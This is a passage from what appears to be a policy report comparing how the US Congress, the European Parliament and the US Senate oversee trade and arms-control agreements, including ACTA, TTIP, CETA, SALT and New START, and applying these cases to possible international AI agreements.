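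She is persuasive about the quality of the deals but may exaggerate the effect of the lapse, because fast track does not oblige presidents to submit agreements to Congress. Biden had it for his first five months in office and did not use it, and Trump could have asked Congress to revive it. Both seem to have preferred to act alone. A law requiring Congress to approve every binding trade agreement would do more than renewing fast track. The Senate Finance Committee has published a summary of one such bill, the Congressional Trade Powers Reform Act of 2026.

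The new deals weaken the argument that fast track is needed because foreign governments will not negotiate without the promise of a clean vote. The United States made many agreements after that promise expired. However, these governments were bargaining under the threat of high tariffs. They may abandon some of what they agreed to when the threat weakens, and AI negotiators may have no comparable threat to make.

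The threat of tariffs weakened on 20 February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that emergency powers did not authorise them. The vote was 6 to 3, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s ‘worldwide tariff’ sets stage for rebuke from Congress* (2026). Public Citizen reports that some countries have since questioned the legality of their deals. This fits the argument in *Trade and the Separation of Powers* that stronger presidential control made trade agreements easier to reach but politically less durable, although the deals are too recent to test that argument well.

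Congress's approval did not fully protect Canada, either. Trump imposed emergency tariffs on Canadian goods in 2025 even though Congress had passed the trade agreement five years earlier. In February 2026 the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind those tariffs, with six Republicans in favour. The Associated Press article *House Votes to Slap Back Trump’s Tariffs on Canada* (2026) described the vote as largely symbolic, because Trump could veto the resolution.

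After the Supreme Court's ruling, Trump turned to a different law, under which tariffs expire after 150 days unless Congress extends them (Bloomberg Government, *Tariffs Are Becoming Congress's Problem*, 2026). Under the emergency law, he could keep his tariffs unless two-thirds of both houses overrode his veto, whereas under the second law he needed a majority of both houses to keep them past 150 days. Any law that gives Congress a say over AI agreements will involve the same choice between letting an agreement stand unless Congress blocks it and requiring Congress to approve it. That choice may matter more than the length of the notice period.

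### An AI testing agreement on the 2015 clock

An agreement between the United States and an ally to accept each other's safety tests of AI models might have qualified for fast track under the 2015 Act, because having to repeat tests to sell in both countries is a barrier to trade. An agreement to restrict dangerous models would have had more trouble qualifying, since the Act covered agreements that remove trade barriers.

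The table shows the earliest day for each step, on the assumption that the talks themselves took no time.

| Step | Earliest day |
|---|---|
| Notice to Congress | 0 |
| Talks open; notice of intention to sign | 90 |
| Signature | 180 |
| Bill reaches Congress, if the final text went there at signature | 210 |
| Trade commission's deadline for its assessment | 285 |

The shortest time from first notice to signature is 180 days, or about six months. This allows up to 30 days of talks, because the text has to be public for only the last 60 days. The Act also required a report, 180 days before signature, on any proposals that could change American laws against unfairly priced imports. A testing agreement should contain no such proposals, but if officials filed the report anyway once talks opened, the earliest signature date would move to day 270.

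Congress could vote on the day the bill arrived, so the shortest practical time to a vote is 210 days, or seven months. Read literally, the Act would have let the president send Congress the final text while he was waiting to sign, so a vote could follow immediately after signature, on day 180. A slower Congress might wait until day 285 for the economic assessment and then use its full 60 session days. At four session days a week, that would take another 15 weeks and put the vote at about day 390. Both houses could work at the same time because the bill would not change tariffs.

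Seven months is a reasonable delay for a lasting agreement about whose tests count, but too long for an urgent deal about a newly discovered danger. The Act had no general exception for emergencies. Notice before talks is the easiest requirement to keep, and 90 days is less warning than Bessent gave of the AI talks with China.

Publishing the text would be harder. A testing agreement might describe the tests in enough detail for a developer to train a model to pass them, or reveal weaknesses that attackers could use. The Act's requirement to publish the text 60 days before signature had no exception for classified material. A better rule would publish the main obligations and give legislators the sensitive annexes in confidence. Congress would have to guard against officials moving embarrassing terms into the annexes, perhaps by letting its own staff with security clearances decide whether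 secrecy was justified.

Other steps would need new participants more than new deadlines. The International Trade Commission studies effects on output, jobs and prices, but legislators would also want to know whether the tests detect dangerous abilities. The trade committees would have to share control with the committees that oversee technology, intelligence and the armed forces. An advisory committee of AI developers would be particularly problematic, because the companies that understand the tests best also have to pass them. Independent researchers with security clearances could provide some of this expertise.

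The ban on amendments suits a settled agreement better than one whose technical details change every few months. The president's older power to cut tariffs offers a partial solution. Under the 2015 Act the president could cut most tariffs by up to half without a vote in Congress, and Trump used this power to carry out an agreement with the European Union in December 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Address Tariff Barriers in Trade Agreements*. Congress could similarly approve an AI agreement and let officials revise its testing thresholds within a set range. Such a range is harder to set for tests than for tariffs, because a small change in a test can make it much easier to pass.

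An agreement with China would probably not have qualified for the fast, guaranteed vote. The 2015 Act denied that vote to agreements with any country in the lowest tier of the State Department's annual report on human trafficking, where the department has repeatedly placed China. Congress did not want to reward such governments with easier access to the American market. But an agreement to limit AI risks may be most valuable with a government that Congress distrusts, and applying the same exclusion to AI agreements would leave that agreement without a guaranteed vote.

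## European trade agreements: the rejection of ACTA and what changed afterwards

The European Union has no equivalent of fast track. Since December 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty took effect, most EU trade agreements have needed the European Parliament's consent, and Parliament decides when to vote. It first rejected a trade agreement on 4 July 2012, when it voted down the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. Governments had negotiated ACTA largely in secret. The European Commission then made its next big negotiation, with the United States, much more open to the public than it had planned.

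### From secret talks to street protests

ACTA would have set common standards for enforcing intellectual property rights, including measures against counterfeit goods at the border and piracy online. EU ministers approved a negotiating mandate in April 2008, and talks began that June with the United States, Japan and eight other countries.

The public first learned what ACTA might contain from a discussion paper posted on WikiLeaks, according to the intellectual property website infojustice. Two American groups sued for the negotiating records in September 2008 but dropped the suit the following June, after the Obama administration had classified the talks as a matter of national security. EU ministers refused a similar request. Crespy and Parks report in *The connection between parliamentary and extra-parliamentary opposition in the EU* that leaked American documents showed officials sharing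 information with industry lobbies but not with public-interest groups. Their study draws on 18 interviews, mostly with ACTA's opponents and their staff.

The Lisbon Treaty took effect halfway through the ACTA talks and gave the European Parliament a veto and the right to full information. In March 2010 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) voted 633 to 13 to demand access to the drafts, according to Parliament's *Resolution on the transparency and state of play* (2010). Negotiators published a draft the next month. However, the Canadian law professor Geist reports that an American document, which campaigners later obtained, described the United States as the "lone hold out" against releasing drafts that summer. Negotiators released a nearly final text in October, and the talks ended in November after 11 rounds.

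Eight countries, including the United States, signed ACTA in October 2011. According to Statewatch, EU ministers adopted the agreement without debate that December at a meeting on agriculture and fisheries. The EU and 22 of its member states signed it in Tokyo on 26 January 2012.

By then protests had begun in Poland. In the Open Society Foundations' *ACTA, European Realpolitik, and Polish Society*, the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group that opposed ACTA, describes how they started. At a meeting on 19 January, officials told campaigners that public consultation was over and that Poland would sign the following week, although the prime minister, Donald Tusk, had earlier suggested otherwise. Panoptykon published the news. Tens of thousands of people joined demonstrations across the country, and Polish MEPs received more than 100,000 emails in a week.

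Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk suspended ratification of ACTA on 3 February 2012, eight days after Poland signed it. He admitted that the government had not consulted enough people (Mann, 2012, *Poland freezes anti-piracy pact ratification*). Two weeks later he asked his allies in the European Parliament to stop the agreement. Germany, which had not signed, said it would wait for Parliament's vote, and several other governments halted ratification. Worldwide, 2.8 million people signed a petition against ACTA, according to a European Parliament press release (2012).

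### The text, the secrecy or the late veto

David Martin, the British Labour MEP who led Parliament's examination of ACTA, told MEPs on 3 July that the fault lay in its text, which required criminal penalties for copying on a "commercial scale" without clearly defining the term. If someone copied a film for a friend, who copied it for another friend, a court might have to decide whether that was piracy or private use. He also feared that internet companies would end up policing their customers. The European Parliament's *Istungi stenogramm* (2012), the verbatim record of the debate, shows that Martin thought some of the campaigners' other fears exaggerated or unfounded.

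But Parliament had welcomed almost the same text in November 2010, by 331 votes to 294 (European Parliament, 2010). That vote was close and did not commit MEPs to consent, so many may already have had doubts. Even so, the text cannot by itself explain why a narrow majority in favour became a large majority against.

The secrecy is more likely to have started the opposition. Crespy and Parks found that complaints about the secrecy united MEPs who disagreed about copyright. Kader Arif, Martin's predecessor, resigned in January 2012 over the lack of openness and the failure to consult civil society, among other complaints, according to the OpenNet Initiative's *Europeans Protest ACTA as More Countries Sign Treaty*.

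Secrecy also made ACTA's vague wording more worrying. Courts can use the record of negotiations to interpret an unclear treaty, but part of ACTA's record was not public, as the civil liberties committee pointed out in the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2012). MEPs therefore could not fully check what the negotiators had meant by "commercial scale".

Still, the ACTA text had been public for more than a year when the large protests began, and MEPs who had demanded openness in March 2010 welcomed the text that November. Disclosure may even have helped ACTA at first. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Parliament* reports that MEPs approved of changes negotiators had made in response to their earlier concerns. Some experimental evidence also suggests that secrecy alone does not turn many people against an agreement. *How interest groups influence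 public opinion* (Dur 2018) found that telling people about closed-door talks only slightly reduced their support for a later trade deal with the United States.

MEPs could veto ACTA but not amend it, according to Scoop's *European Parliament Rejects ACTA* (2012). An MEP who disliked the chapter on the internet could therefore oppose it only by also rejecting the border measures against counterfeit goods. Parliament had gained its veto 20 months after ministers settled the mandate, too late to influence the original aims. It made recommendations during the talks, but Arif complained that negotiators rejected several of them.

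The Commission also sought legal review late, asking the EU's Court of Justice whether ACTA respected fundamental rights only after the EU had signed it. Such opinions took about two years, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *European Parliament Rejects Referral of ACTA to EU High Court* (2012). The trade commissioner, Karel De Gucht, and many conservatives wanted Parliament to wait for the opinion. Marc Tarabella, a Belgian socialist, asked whether it was normal to check an agreement's legality after negotiating it. The majority refused to wait, and many of the MEPs who had wanted to wait then abstained. Parliament rejected ACTA by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. That result makes ACTA's supporters look more isolated than they were, but ACTA would still have lost heavily if every abstainer had voted for it.

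The difference between 2010 and 2012 was public attention. Dür and Mateo (2014) conclude that a few citizen groups made ACTA a prominent issue, which brought in more groups and eventually turned decision-makers against it. Crespy and Parks agree that protest changed the majority, but stress that the protesters needed allies inside Parliament. They also found that campaigners had been becoming discouraged in late 2011 and considering legal action instead.

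These causes most plausibly worked together. The vague text gave people something to fear, and the secrecy made official reassurances hard to believe. Protests then turned both into a political problem just as Parliament had to approve or reject the agreement. Earlier consultation might have produced a clearer text or a separate agreement on counterfeit goods. It might also have led to the same protests two years sooner, when governments could have responded without backing out of an agreement they had already signed.

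### The American plan to avoid a vote

The Obama administration planned to join ACTA without a vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The Proposed Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement* (2010) explained that Congress would vote only if the agreement required changes to American law or new money. The administration maintained that ACTA required no legal changes, and at first treated it as a sole executive agreement.

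Senator Ron Wyden, who chaired a subcommittee on trade, challenged this in October 2011. In a letter described by his office (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2011), he distinguished between carrying out an agreement, which might need no new law, and joining it. The distinction matters because a country that promises to keep its present laws gives up some freedom to change them, and in the United States that freedom belongs to Congress.

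In *Anti-counterfeiting agreement raises constitutional concerns*, the law professors Goldsmith and Lessig argued that the president has no independent power over intellectual property. They also found no long practice of making sole executive agreements on it, whereas presidents have long used such agreements to settle claims against foreign governments.

In March 2012 the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, offered a different justification, writing to Wyden that Congress had already called for such agreements in the PRO-IP Act, a 2008 law on intellectual property. This would have made ACTA a congressional-executive agreement, authorised in advance. But the section Koh cited sets out the aims of a plan for federal agencies, one of which is to work with other countries on international standards. It does not mention making agreements, and Congress passed it after the ACTA talks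 had started. Lawfare's *The Doubtful Constitutionality of ACTA as an Ex Ante Congressional-Executive Agreement* also questioned Koh's argument.

Koh's critics had the better case. If a general instruction to work with other countries can authorise a binding agreement, Congress has unintentionally authorised many agreements. No court ruled on the question, because the United States signed ACTA but never ratified it.

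ACTA failed even though the US government did not seek approval from Congress. After Parliament's vote, Alan Drewsen of the International Trademark Association predicted that ACTA would go ahead without the EU, according to the Associated Press' *EU Parliament rejects ACTA anti-piracy treaty* (2012). But the agreement needed six ratifications, and only Japan ratified it.

How much Europe lost by rejecting ACTA depends on which of its supporters were right. Business groups thought it would raise standards abroad. De Gucht told MEPs that it would change nothing in EU law, in which case Europeans lost no protection at home when Parliament rejected it. The benefits abroad were also uncertain. Parliament's civil liberties committee noted that China, Russia, Brazil and Pakistan, where it said the worst infringements occurred, had not been invited to sign. The rejection most clearly damaged the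 EU's credibility as a negotiator, since the EU had helped to lead the talks and then refused the result.

### Consulting 150,000 people about TTIP

In June 2013 EU ministers authorised talks on the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a broad trade agreement with the United States. The mandate included investor–state dispute settlement, which lets a foreign company bring a claim against a government before private arbitrators instead of national judges. Campaigners feared that companies would use it to challenge health and environmental laws.

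In January 2014 the Commission suspended talks on investment protection until it had consulted the public, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Investor-State Dispute Settlement and the TTIP*. The consultation was partly a response to criticism of the talks' secrecy, according to IISD (2014), a think tank on sustainable development. It ran in every EU language from 27 March to 13 July. For each of 12 issues, the Commission described the usual approach, explained its own aims and showed sample wording from the EU's draft agreement with Canada, so people could comment on actual legal language.

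They sent 149,399 replies. According to the European Commission's *Online public consultation on investment protection and investor-to-state dispute settlement (ISDS)* (2015), about 97 percent came through campaign groups that supplied ready-made answers:

| Type of reply | Number |
|---|---|
| Collective replies, without duplicates | 139,464 |
| Exact duplicates | 6,346 |
| Individual replies from citizens | 3,144 |
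| Individual replies from organisations | 445 |

About 50,000 of the collective replies gave the same answer to all 12 questions, that the mechanism should not be in TTIP. Britain, Austria and Germany supplied 79 percent of all replies. The consultation was therefore a poor measure of European opinion, but it did show how many people campaigners could mobilise, which had mattered with ACTA.

Critics thought the Commission had asked the wrong question. ETUCE's *ISDS in TTIP remains toxic* (2015), from a federation of teachers' unions, complained that the Commission would not drop the mechanism even though 97 percent of respondents opposed it or TTIP itself. The Commission's 97 percent figure was actually the share of replies sent collectively, though most of those were hostile. The Commission had some excuse for asking only how the mechanism should work, since all the member states had agreed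 to include it on certain conditions. But it consulted the public on the most controversial part of the mandate nine months after ministers had approved it. A consultation before June 2013 could have asked whether to include the mechanism.

### What the Commission changed

The new trade commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, said the replies showed "huge scepticism" about the mechanism (Requejo, 2015). The Commission identified four areas for improvement: governments' right to regulate, the working of the tribunals, their relationship with national courts, and appeals.

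In November 2015 the Commission formally proposed to the United States a permanent investment court with government-appointed judges and an appeal tribunal. The proposal also protected the right to regulate more explicitly. It closely matched the four areas, so the consultation probably influenced the design. But pressure from Parliament may have mattered more. MEPs had called for a new system with public judges that July, and the Commission knew it would need their consent.

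The Commission also became much more open about the rest of the talks. In October 2014 EU ministers published the negotiating mandate, which had already leaked. From January 2015 the Commission published many of the EU's proposed texts. It later let all MEPs use secure reading rooms to see confidential documents, including drafts that combined both sides' proposals. National legislators obtained similar access, and those in Germany had it from February 2016.

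Publishing the EU's proposals did little to weaken its bargaining position, because American negotiators received them anyway. A government gains more from hiding the concessions it might make later, and the EU kept those secret. The American proposals also stayed secret until Greenpeace published leaked drafts in May 2016. The public could therefore read the EU's requests but usually not the American ones. Legislators could see more in the reading rooms but, like the confidential advisers in American trade talks, could not show the drafts to outside experts.

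None of this produced an agreement. The United States had not accepted the investment court, and the two sides still disagreed widely on government contracts, farm goods and protected food names. Sigmar Gabriel, Germany's economy minister, said in August 2016 that the talks had in effect failed. The last round took place that October, a month before Donald Trump won the American presidential election. In 2019 EU ministers declared the mandate obsolete.

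The consultation can hardly have caused this failure, because it delayed only the investment chapter while negotiators continued with the others. Public opposition is a more plausible cause, because it was strong in Germany and Austria and made it harder for European governments to make concessions on food and investment. This opposition began while the talks were still fairly secret, so the later openness cannot have created it, although each published text gave campaigners new material. The Commission's reforms came too late to show whether openness from the start would have built more trust.

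### Wallonia and the EU–Canada agreement

The consultation had its most lasting effect on a different agreement, the EU's Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) with Canada. The two sides had finished negotiating CETA in 2014 with the older kind of arbitration. In February 2016, after a legal review of the text but before signature, they announced that they had replaced that arbitration with an investment court like the one the EU wanted in TTIP.

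The Commission had hoped to conclude CETA with the consent of the European Parliament alone. Under pressure from national governments, it proposed in July 2016 to treat CETA as a mixed agreement, which every member state would also have to sign and ratify. In Belgium, several regional and community parliaments also had to approve it, and the federal government could not sign without their authorisation.

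On 14 October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia refused that authorisation, blocking an agreement that all the other member states were ready to sign. Wallonia is a French-speaking region with about 3.6 million people, less than one percent of the EU's population. Its leader, Paul Magnette, objected to the investment court and wanted stronger guarantees for farmers and public services.

EU and Canadian leaders had to cancel a summit planned for 27 October. Belgium's governments reached a compromise that day, and the EU and Canada signed CETA on 30 October. Wallonia obtained a joint statement on how to interpret the agreement and a series of Belgian declarations, but no change to the text itself. In one declaration, Belgium promised to ask the Court of Justice whether CETA's investment court was lawful. The Court ruled in 2019 that it was.

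Critics of legislative approval often cite Wallonia as a warning, and it does show how much power a unanimity rule gives a small legislature. But the delay lasted only three days, after more than seven years of negotiation and legal work. The Walloon parliament had passed a resolution against the agreement in April, so the other governments had six months' warning. They might have avoided the crisis by negotiating with Magnette that summer.

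Wallonia's refusal was powerful because it came before the EU had signed CETA. Once the EU had signed, it could use provisional application, which brings parts of an agreement into effect before every party has ratified it. EU law allows ministers to authorise this when they decide to sign, without waiting for Parliament. With CETA they waited for MEPs' consent, which came in February 2017 by 408 votes to 254. Most of the agreement, including the tariff cuts, took effect that September, but the investment court had to wait for ratification by every member state.

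Provisional application greatly weakened the national vetoes. Once it began in September 2017, CETA's tariff cuts continued unless someone acted to end them, so a parliament could no longer block them by doing nothing. Cyprus's parliament voted against CETA in 2020, but the government did not formally notify the EU that ratification had failed, and the agreement stayed in effect. As of 2024, ten of the 27 member states had still not ratified it.

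This arrangement is easier to defend for tariffs, which governments can restore, than for commitments that cannot be undone. Two governments could provisionally apply an agreement to warn each other of dangerous AI incidents, and stop if a parliament objected. But if the agreement also required them to share details of how to attack an AI system, they could not take that information back after a parliament voted against it.

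The EU has since tried to avoid a repeat of CETA. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that the EU could conclude nearly all of a trade agreement with Singapore by itself, but needed the member states' consent for the provisions on investor–state disputes and some kinds of investment. The EU then split the agreement in two. The trade part entered into force in 2019 with only the European Parliament's approval, while the investment part went to national parliaments as well.

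The EU could join the Council of Europe's AI convention on its members' behalf partly because that convention exempts national security, which EU law leaves to national governments. An agreement on military AI would be much harder to conclude without approval from national parliaments and, in Belgium, perhaps from regional ones too.

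## Nuclear arms control and the US Senate

The closest precedents for an agreement to limit military AI are probably the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) singles out the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which set detailed technical limits on two rivals' weapons and let each check the other's compliance. Diplomats negotiated such treaties in private, but two-thirds of the senators present then had to consent to them.

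### Two agreements in 1972

On 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow, the first results of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each country defend only two areas against incoming missiles, with at most 100 interceptors in each. The Interim Agreement stopped both countries from starting to build new launchers for long-range land-based missiles and limited their missile submarines.

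Two weeks later the Secretary of State recommended sending the ABM Treaty, which had no end date, to the Senate, and the Interim Agreement to both houses for approval by joint resolution. The Interim Agreement was handled differently because it was limited in scope and time and would apply only until the two sides negotiated a fuller treaty, according to the State Department (1972). The papers given to legislators also included agreed interpretations and important unilateral statements.

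The Senate consented to the ABM Treaty in August 1972 by 88 votes to 2. Both houses approved the Interim Agreement in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 92-448* (1972), which Nixon signed on 30 September. Both agreements entered into force on 3 October, 130 days after signature.

Congress used its joint resolution approving the Interim Agreement to influence the next negotiation. The agreement had left the Soviet Union with more land-based missiles than the United States. Senator Henry Jackson's amendment to the resolution did not change the text Nixon had signed, but it called for equal limits in future agreements. SALT II set equal overall ceilings seven years later.

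The two governments began observing the limits before Congress had acted. They agreed that neither would do anything the texts prohibited unless one of them announced that it would not go ahead with the agreements. The Defense Secretary then suspended work on a missile-defence site in Montana. Nixon's lawyers had to consider whether the two governments' agreement to observe the limits early was itself an arms limit that needed approval.

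### The law on arms limits

The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 restricts a president's power to limit American weapons by agreement. As now worded in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, it bars officials from using that Act or any other to oblige the United States to reduce or limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". To do that, they need an Article II treaty or further legislation. The rule covered any limit until Congress added the test of military significance in 1994.

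In *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* (1972), the Justice Department concluded that the standstill was lawful. It reasoned that Congress had wanted to stop presidents from making arms agreements on their own, whereas Nixon was asking for its approval and only preserving the status quo in the meantime. The department acknowledged "a technical argument to the contrary". That argument was fairly strong, since the United States had accepted a limit before Congress voted, but the limit was temporary and either government could end it.

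A standstill could also help with an urgent AI agreement, because the limits would apply from signature while legislators studied the text. But it would be harder to arrange for private developers. Nixon could halt work in Montana because the government was paying for it, and defence contracts normally allow the government to cancel. A president would need some other legal power, or the company's cooperation, to pause a training run that an AI company was funding itself.

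The 1961 Act applies to commitments that "obligate" the United States, so whether it would cover an agreement on military AI depends partly on whether the agreement is binding. A non-binding promise such as the Shenzhen understanding probably falls outside it.

A binding ban on weapons that choose their own targets would very likely fall within the Act. Its definition of arms control, in the U.S. Code's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, covers "armed forces and armaments of all kinds", not only nuclear weapons. A promise that an officer will approve every strike is a less clear case, because it limits how the armed forces fight and not what weapons they have. An administration could also argue that such a promise has no military significance if American commanders already follow the same rule, though the promise would keep them from changing that rule in a war.

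The Act would probably not cover a limit on how companies train commercial models, even models with military uses. Another section of the same law separately mentions "technology with potential military application", which suggests that Congress did not regard all such technology as armaments. If the limit also applied to models that the Defense Department trained for its own use, the case for requiring a treaty or statute would be much stronger.

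A president might also claim to be acting under constitutional powers rather than any Act. The wording leaves some room for this claim, but accepting it would defeat the purpose that the government's own lawyers identified in 1972.

Many senators want a stricter rule than the statute, which allows arms limits to be approved by legislation as well as by treaty. When the Senate approved the New START treaty in 2010, it declared that militarily significant arms limits "may be made only pursuant to the treaty-making power". That declaration could not repeal the statute. The Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) concluded that Congress could even authorise a president to change an existing arms control treaty by executive agreement. A president could therefore lawfully ask both houses to approve limits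 on military AI, but senators would probably object.

### Four treaties and their fates

The Senate's treatment of four later treaties ranged from near-unanimous approval to outright rejection:

| Treaty | Signed | Senate action | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | June 1979 | No vote | Never entered into force, but both sides largely observed it |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | December 1987 | Approved 93–5, May 1988 | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
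| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | September 1996 | Rejected 48–51, October 1999 | Not in force |
| New START | April 2010 | Approved 71–26, December 2010 | Russia suspended participation in 2023; expired in February 2026 |

SALT II was already short of votes when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and President Jimmy Carter withdrew it from Senate consideration. *Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements* (Woolf, 2015) describes how President Ronald Reagan, who had opposed the treaty, pledged not to undercut its central limits. He kept to that policy until 1985, when the treaty would have expired. The limits therefore still constrained both countries without a Senate vote, although Reagan could have abandoned them at any time.

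The INF Treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. The Senate approved it less than six months after signature, which shows that winning a two-thirds vote need not take long when a treaty has broad support.

The test-ban treaty would have prohibited all nuclear explosions. More senators voted against it than for it, so it would have failed even under a simple-majority rule. American ratification alone would not have brought the treaty into force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it. Eight of them, including the United States, had not done so by 2015.

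New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, about 30 percent fewer than before, and restored the inspections that had ended when START expired in December 2009. The Senate approved it 258 days after the two presidents signed it. A week before the vote, a supporter complained that the United States had gone more than a year without inspectors in Russia (Congressional Record, 2010). But about four months of that gap came before the signing, so the Senate was not responsible for all of it.

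Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist at the Congressional Research Service, counts around 20 agreements in the 60 years to 2015 that affected American weapons or military activities. The Senate voted down only the test ban. It did not vote on three other treaties that it would probably have rejected at the time, and it later approved two of them. The count leaves out agreements that presidents never negotiated for fear the Senate would reject them.

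### Senators at the negotiations

In 1985, three nuclear treaties signed in the previous decade still lacked the Senate's consent. Robert Byrd, the Democratic leader, thought senators became involved too late. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group*, he argued that the Foreign Relations Committee became expert on each treaty while the rest of the Senate began to understand it only after the talks had ended.

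Byrd and the Republican leader, Bob Dole, proposed a bipartisan group of senators to follow the talks with the Soviet Union. The Senate approved their resolution unanimously on 3 January 1985, and Dole's office announced this the next day in *Dole, Byrd Select Senate Observers for Arms Talks with Soviets* (1985). The Arms Control Observer Group had five senators from each party, plus the two leaders. Its members ranged from Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, to Malcolm Wallop, a conservative Republican.

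The observers could join the American delegation, question negotiators in confidence and meet Soviet delegates informally. They and their staff attended closed briefings, and some staff could read classified papers. The observers were supposed to advise the negotiators and report to the Senate, but they did not negotiate. The arrangement kept the talks secret from the public while giving some of the senators who would vote on the treaty a chance to object before it was signed.

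While the group was active, the Senate approved the INF Treaty 93–5 in 1988 and START 93–6 in 1992. American negotiators valued senators' involvement. A participant in the INF talks recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) that the delegation was "painfully aware" of treaties that had failed in the Senate, and so kept a core group of senators engaged throughout.

Still, both treaties had advantages that SALT II lacked. Republican presidents negotiated them, relations with Moscow were improving, and each had far stronger provisions for inspection. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that it is hard to separate the group's influence from the strong support for arms control at the time. Its history of the group gives no example of a clause negotiators changed on a senator's advice.

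New START is a harder test of the idea. In 1999 the Senate had broadened the group's remit and renamed it the National Security Working Group. During the 2009–2010 talks, the group opened its briefings to every member of the Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees, and about half of those invited came. Only two senators travelled to observe the negotiations. Of the 13 Republicans who voted for New START, four belonged to the group.

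Senator Jon Kyl, the Republicans' main negotiator on the treaty, used the meetings to attack it in front of his colleagues, according to a congressional aide the Federation interviewed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which supports reviving the original group, suggests that the meetings also helped Kyl establish himself among Republicans as an expert. It concludes that leaders should choose members who are serious about the process.

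That is sensible advice if it means choosing people who will study the subject, but not if it means leaving out opponents. An observer who dislikes the treaty still helps the negotiators if he finds a real weakness before it is signed. Carl Levin, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, said that the New START briefings let the administration deal with senators' concerns early and avoid problems later. Early access probably works best by answering undecided senators' questions, and it can do little about those who oppose any agreement.

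### Conditions and their price

*Arms Control Ratification* (Woolf, 2015) found that the Senate had never required changes to an arms control treaty's terms as a condition of its consent. Almost all the conditions the Senate set concerned American policy, so the other side did not have to agree to them.

The Senate attached 14 conditions, 3 understandings and 12 declarations to its approval of New START. According to the full text, in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction* (2010), the conditions bound the president, the understandings went into the instrument of ratification, and the declarations expressed the Senate's intent.

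Some conditions concerned oversight, requiring the president to certify every year that the United States could detect Russian cheating and to report each January on whether Russia was complying. At least 15 days before the treaty's joint commission met to consider certain technical changes, he also had to ask the leaders of the Foreign Relations Committee whether any proposal was an amendment that needed the Senate's consent. An AI treaty that let experts update its testing thresholds could include the same consultation rule, which would warn legislators of revisions without requiring a vote on each one.

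Other conditions concerned funding. The president had to certify that he intended to modernise or replace American bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, and to seek full funding for two nuclear facilities once their designs were complete. If Congress provided less money than his ten-year plan for the weapons complex required, he had 60 days to report on how he would make up the shortfall and whether the United States should remain in the treaty.

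These terms resulted from months of bargaining. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START* reports that in May 2010 the Obama administration promised the weapons complex an extra $10 billion over ten years, largely to satisfy Kyl. In November, after Republicans gained six Senate seats, Kyl said there was not enough time to finish the treaty that year. A Senate aide said "the price for New START just went up". The administration went ahead without Kyl and won votes from other Republicans.

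Kyl voted against the treaty despite the extra money, but the promise of it helped persuade other senators. Thad Cochran, a Republican who had worried that the funding would not last, said in *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction* (Cochran, 2010) that President Obama had assured him he would request the money for as long as he was president. Similarly, in *The United States and SALT* (1979), a film held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said he had supported SALT I in 1972, despite its unequal limits, because Nixon had committed himself to modernising American forces.

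People who want fewer nuclear weapons may find it perverse to win Senate votes for a treaty by agreeing to rebuild the weapons industry. Supporters of the bargain can answer that a smaller arsenal needs to be reliable, and that some of the spending would have happened anyway. Senators asked to approve a treaty limiting one kind of military AI might likewise demand more money for the kinds that remained legal. Whether the treaty was still worthwhile would depend on how dangerous those systems were.

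Opponents also complained about haste. Senator Mike Enzi argued that the Senate had taken more than a year over earlier treaties of this importance, and that not every senator had received the full negotiating record. The INF Treaty is a counterexample to his first point, and the Senate and its committees had held more than 20 hearings and briefings on New START. His second point is harder to answer. The administration gave senators summaries, so they had to trust the people who wrote them and, as with ACTA, could not fully check what negotiators had meant. However, diplomats may speak less frankly if they expect a hundred senators to read the record.

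### Leaving without a vote

Presidents have taken the United States out of arms control treaties without a vote. George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it did so six months later. Donald Trump took the country out of the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it. His administration also left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over other members' territory (Congressional Research Service, 2023).

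A month before Bush's announcement, government lawyers at the Office of Legal Counsel argued in *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty* (2001) that making treaties is an executive power and that the Senate's consent is a specific exception to it. They concluded that any treaty power the Constitution does not mention, including the power to withdraw, belongs to the president. They added that a president may need to end a treaty quickly because it has become obsolete or the other side has broken it.

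The lawyers' practical argument is stronger than their constitutional one. The Constitution does not specify how the US leaves a treaty, so it could equally be read as requiring the Senate's consent to leave a treaty that needed its consent to join. The long practice of presidents ending treaties supports the lawyers, but presidents created much of that practice themselves. In 1979 senators challenged Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, but the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without settling the question.

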